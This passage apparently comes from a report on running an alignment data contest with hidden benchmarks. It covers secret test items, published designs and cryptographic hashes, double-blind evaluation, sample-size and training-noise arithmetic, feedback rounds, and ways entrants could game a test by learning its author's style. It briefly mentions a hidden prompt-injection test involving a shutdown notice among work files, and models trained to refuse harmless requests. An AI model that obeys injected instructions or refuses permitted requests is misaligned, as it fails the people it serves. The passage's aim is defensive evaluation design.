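Entrants who can't see a test have to trust that it measures what the organiser claims, and that the organiser didn't change it after seeing the results. Truong and colleagues suggest that organisers keep a benchmark's content (such as the questions, answer keys and scoring thresholds) private but publish its design, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does.

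The publisher of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, keeps current questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Similarly, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs all vendors' face-recognition software on the same secret data and publishes detailed results. An alignment contest could follow the SAT's example by publishing studies of how well scores on its hidden test predict the behaviour of a set of reference models in longer agent tasks.

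A detailed design also helps entrants target the test. Truong and colleagues review economic research on hiding the weights given to different measures. In one model, the evaluator announces two possible sets of weights and later picks one at random, which makes it risky to specialise. This can work better than any fully transparent rule if entrants dislike risk and know more than the evaluator about their own strengths. A contest could announce that agent tasks will count for either 30% or 70% of the score, then choose between the two by public lottery after the deadline.

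The organiser can prove that it didn't change the test by publishing a cryptographic hash of the items and scoring code before the contest opens. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file changes the hash. When the organiser later releases the items, anyone can recalculate the hash. If the test doesn't exist yet, the organiser can commit only to the procedure for writing it.

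An outside group could also own the test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a trial in which Google and partners including MLCommons tested a Gemini model inside a secure computing environment. Google couldn't see the prompts, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. With this method, a contest could use a test that even its organiser had never read, so its staff couldn't leak the questions. The method keeps the test secret but doesn't show that the questions are good.

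### How many items and training runs a contest needs

Suppose two entries produce models with true pass rates of 70% and 75%. The organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of items needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ 0.05²

where V is the variance of the difference on a single item. If the models answer different items, V is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.40, and each model needs about 1,250 items. If both answer the same items, they will often pass and fail together. When only one of the two passes on 20% of the items, V falls to about 0.20, and 620 items are enough.

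This calculation compares two particular models, so it leaves out training noise. With k training runs per entry and a training noise of s points, the standard error of the difference, in points, is roughly

√(2s² ÷ k + 1,975 ÷ n)

Multiplying this by 2.8 gives the smallest difference that the organiser has an 80% chance of detecting. The table shows this difference for the 5 points of training noise assumed earlier and for a more favourable 2 points.

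| Items | Training runs per entry | Detectable difference, training noise of 2 points | Detectable difference, training noise of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 8.5 | 20.0 |
| 200 | 5 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| 1,600 | 5 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| 1,600 | 25 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

With little training noise, 1,600 items and five runs are enough to detect a difference of 5 points. With 5 points of noise, detecting that difference takes about 25 runs per entry, and no number of items can make up for having only five runs. The organiser should therefore measure the noise before announcing the prizes, by training ten models on one dataset. At the earlier estimate of about $360 per run, this costs about $3,600.

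These figures apply to a comparison of two entries chosen in advance. If the organiser compares the winner with each of 14 other finalists, it needs a stricter threshold to avoid false positives. With 2 points of noise, 1,600 items and five runs, this raises the detectable difference from 4.7 to about 6.3 points. Finalists closer than that to the winner could share the prize.

The items also have to be independent. If a language model writes 1,600 items by filling in 160 templates ten times each, and results on items from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, the test is about as informative as 430 independent items. Ghosh and colleagues list such padding among the ways a benchmark can fail, and recommend reporting the number of original prompts and templates.

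Adding test items doesn't correct a poor grader either. MLCommons cites research in which disagreement between automatic graders about individual items caused 44% to 61% of the measurement variance in safety evaluations. It plans to have humans review the disputed cases, since these are often the hardest and most important.

Agent tasks are slow to write and run, so a far evaluation may have only 200 of them. With five runs per entry, the smallest difference it could detect would be 9.5 points at best. That would be enough to notice the 15-point gap between Entries A and B in the first section's agent test, but not to rank several good entries.

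### How much feedback to release

Without scores from hidden items, honest entrants may have little idea how they are doing, since public scores can be as poor a guide as they were in the 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge. But every hidden score requires the organiser to train a model, so one round of feedback for 150 entrants costs about $54,000. A contest could add one round of feedback to the two-round plan described earlier:

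1. Before it opens, the organiser publishes 200 sample items, the test's design and the hash.
2. Halfway through, it trains one model on each draft submission and tests it on 400 hidden items that it will not use again. Each entrant receives a single score, rounded to the nearest 5 points.
3. After the deadline, it trains one model on each final submission and uses 400 new items to choose 15 finalists.
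4. It trains five new models on each finalist's data and tests them on 1,600 more new items, as well as on agent tasks that entrants have not seen.

This takes 375 training runs, or about $135,000, plus 2,600 items for $78,000 at the assumed price, before the agent tasks.

Rounding the feedback loses little useful information, because a score from one run and 400 items has a standard error of about 3 points even if training noise is only 2 points. The Ladder would add little protection here, because it is designed for entrants who submit many times. Learning the feedback items would not directly help an entrant, since the later stages use new items.

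Scores for separate topics would help honest entrants more, but would also show dishonest ones which topics to target. As a compromise, the organiser could report only whether an entry did better than the comparison model on each broad topic. The organiser could also warn entrants if their data made the model refuse more harmless requests, since correcting this is an improvement in itself.

### When every version has the same author

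Knowing the old items may still help with new ones if the same person or language model writes every version. This happened with Tice and colleagues' held-back Textbook questions. If an organiser wrote a new version every month with the same model and prompt, each would probably still be a near evaluation.

Publishing old versions makes this worse. Entrants may demand the retired items to check the results, but after five rounds with 1,600 final items each, they would have 8,000 examples of the organiser's style. They could train a language model on these examples to generate any number of similar documents, none of which would contain a future test item. The organiser could instead release a random sample of each retired version and let an independent auditor read the rest.

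LiveBench and the K Prize partly avoid the problem because many of their questions start from events the organisers do not control, such as a new competition or a newly reported bug. Alignment tests have no similar supply of new dilemmas with agreed answers. An organiser could draw on incident reports about AI agents or on ordinary workplace records, but somebody would still have to turn them into test scenarios, and that person's habits could reappear in the scenarios.

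Using several writers helps if they work independently. AILuminate's three suppliers came from different organisations, but all wrote to the same list of hazards and types of user. Suppliers who use the same language model could also produce very similar items. The organiser of a data contest could give each writing team only a short description of the disposition and let the team choose its own situations, formats and tools.

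If several teams write the test items, the organizer could keep one team's items entirely out of the public evaluation and the feedback. Suppose Entry E scores 20 points above the comparison model on new items from teams whose earlier items entrants have seen, but only 8 points above it on items from the unseen team. Entry F scores 15 points above the comparison model on the first group and 14 on the second. Entry F's data probably taught the model something that doesn't depend on who wrote the question, while much of Entry E's gain probably came from familiar style or subjects. With about 500 items from each team and five training runs, a 12-point drop would be unlikely to be due to chance.

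If the organiser publishes the unseen team's items, that team can't serve as the unseen team again. The next round needs another team, or a far evaluation that changes more than who wrote the items. For example, Chen and colleagues' hidden test for prompt injection required the model to use tools. Knowing only how test questions usually sound would help a model little in a folder of ordinary work files, where a shutdown notice is one message among fifty.
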